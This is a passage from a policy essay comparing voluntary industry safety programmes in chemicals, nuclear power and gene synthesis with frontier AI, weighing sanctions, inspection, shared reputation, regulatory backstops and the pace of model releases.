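The missing 20% matters more here than it would in the chemical industry. If companies responsible for 80% of pollution clean up, the public gets most of the benefit. But someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and has good reason to look for one.

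Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers, including members of the consortium, shipped them. No public register records which orders companies refuse, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison for this industry.

Fear of a shared disaster seems to have sustained the norm, with some help from government. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace that policy.

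### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

The table compares the three industries with frontier AI. It includes competition because King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to worry about its competitors.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
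|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, exposure to the regulator | Little beyond exclusion | None run by the industry |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then audits from 2005 | Every 24 months, by the industry's own body | Mostly left to each company | Short outside tests, and a few evaluators inside two companies |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Strong for a deliberate attack | Strong for a catastrophe, weak for ordinary faults |
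| Number of firms | About 1,500, roughly a tenth of them members | 26 | Many, some of them small | Five leading developers, with others close behind |
| Regulator in reserve | Enforces separate pollution laws | Can close a plant | Guidance and conditions on research funding | Strongest in the EU, unpredictable in the United States |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited | Strong | Very strong |

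Sanctions are the weakest part of AI's voluntary safety norms. The Seoul commitments have no procedure for expelling a signatory, and a developer that ignores them keeps its customers and its insurance. As of late 2025, insurance policies for AI covered only small and medium accidents, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, so no insurer can yet require good testing as a condition of covering a catastrophe. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another, as it did in the chemical industry.

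METR's access at Anthropic is the closest equivalent to an INPO inspection, since METR's staff can look at the company's practices as well as its models. But that access covers only one developer, and METR can't raise a company's insurance premiums. Nuclear operators could also open their plants to one another at little commercial risk, while an AI company that let a rival's engineers watch it train a model would reveal how to build its product.

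A shared reputation gives AI developers some reason to police each other. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, concluded that an industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". The same would probably be true after an AI disaster. For everyday faults, though, customers can tell one chatbot from another, and a company may gain when its rival is embarrassed. A joint programme can also shield careless firms. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others once the industry had set up its programme. This benefited members, but it also gave them less to fear from each other's carelessness.

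The small number of AI firms is an advantage, because five companies can meet in one room and notice who is cheating, which 1,500 can't. The difficulty is with developers that don't take part. Each company that publishes system cards adds something useful even if others don't, as with cutting pollution. But keeping help with weapons away from criminals is more like the problem in gene synthesis, because one capable model without safeguards may be enough to provide that help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says the Frontier Model Forum is the beginnings of an INPO for AI, but has "a very long way to go".

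AI developers now face something like a backup regulator. The European Commission can demand access to a model, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could take one offline when it suspended Claude Fable 5. INPO's threat worked because nuclear operators knew what the NRC expected of them and what it could do if they fell short. The American government published no findings when it suspended Fable 5, so other developers could learn that it might act against them but not how to avoid it.

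### A reactor doesn't change every two months

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars who draw on nuclear safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting them to AI. The main reason for doubt is how quickly AI models change. A reactor changes little in the two years between INPO inspections, and a valve fault at one plant is a useful warning to every plant with the same valves. At its 2026 pace of one main release every 57 days, OpenAI would release about 13 models between inspections, and most would be replaced before an inspector saw them.

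Auditors could inspect the company instead of the model, since its procedures change more slowly. Embedded evaluators do this, and the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will do so in part. The chemical industry tried a version of this when it certified management systems, but researchers could detect no effect on emissions or accidents. INPO looks at how operators run their plants, and its findings cost them money. An AI audit that only confirms that a company has a testing procedure would be closer to the chemical industry's certification than to INPO's inspections. To do better, auditors would have to check the procedure against particular releases, for example by rerunning some of the tests on the current model.

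Measurement is harder in AI too. King and Lenox could follow a plant for ten years because a pound of arsenic was the same in 1996 as in 1987. AI test scores from 2023 often can't be compared with those from 2026, because the tests have changed. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI models change far faster than factories.

AI has also not had a disaster like those that started the programmes in chemicals and nuclear power. A disaster is not always needed, since DNA companies began screening orders without one. But those companies agreed to check each order, which costs much less than holding back a flagship product.

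### What three cases can show

These three programmes are well known partly because they lasted, so their survival does not show that voluntary norms usually last. If industries had started 30 such programmes and 27 had collapsed within five years, a researcher looking for well-documented examples today would probably still choose from the three that remained.

The cases also come from an unusual set of industries. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes appear in industries that the public thinks can't control themselves or are inherently unsafe. Companies in industries the public trusts more may feel less pressure to keep their promises, or may never make any.

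Choosing different cases could also lead to a different conclusion. Under the American 33/50 programme, companies pledged to cut their releases of certain chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Some economists credit the programme with large reductions that continued for years after it ended, while others find that it achieved little.

The three cases are better evidence about how norms work than about how often they last. Responsible Care shows that a programme can survive for decades without being effective. INPO makes it plausible that competing pressures can be overcome when inspection carries a financial penalty and a regulator is watching. It can't show which of those conditions was necessary, because nuclear operators had both from early on, along with limited competition and a recent accident.
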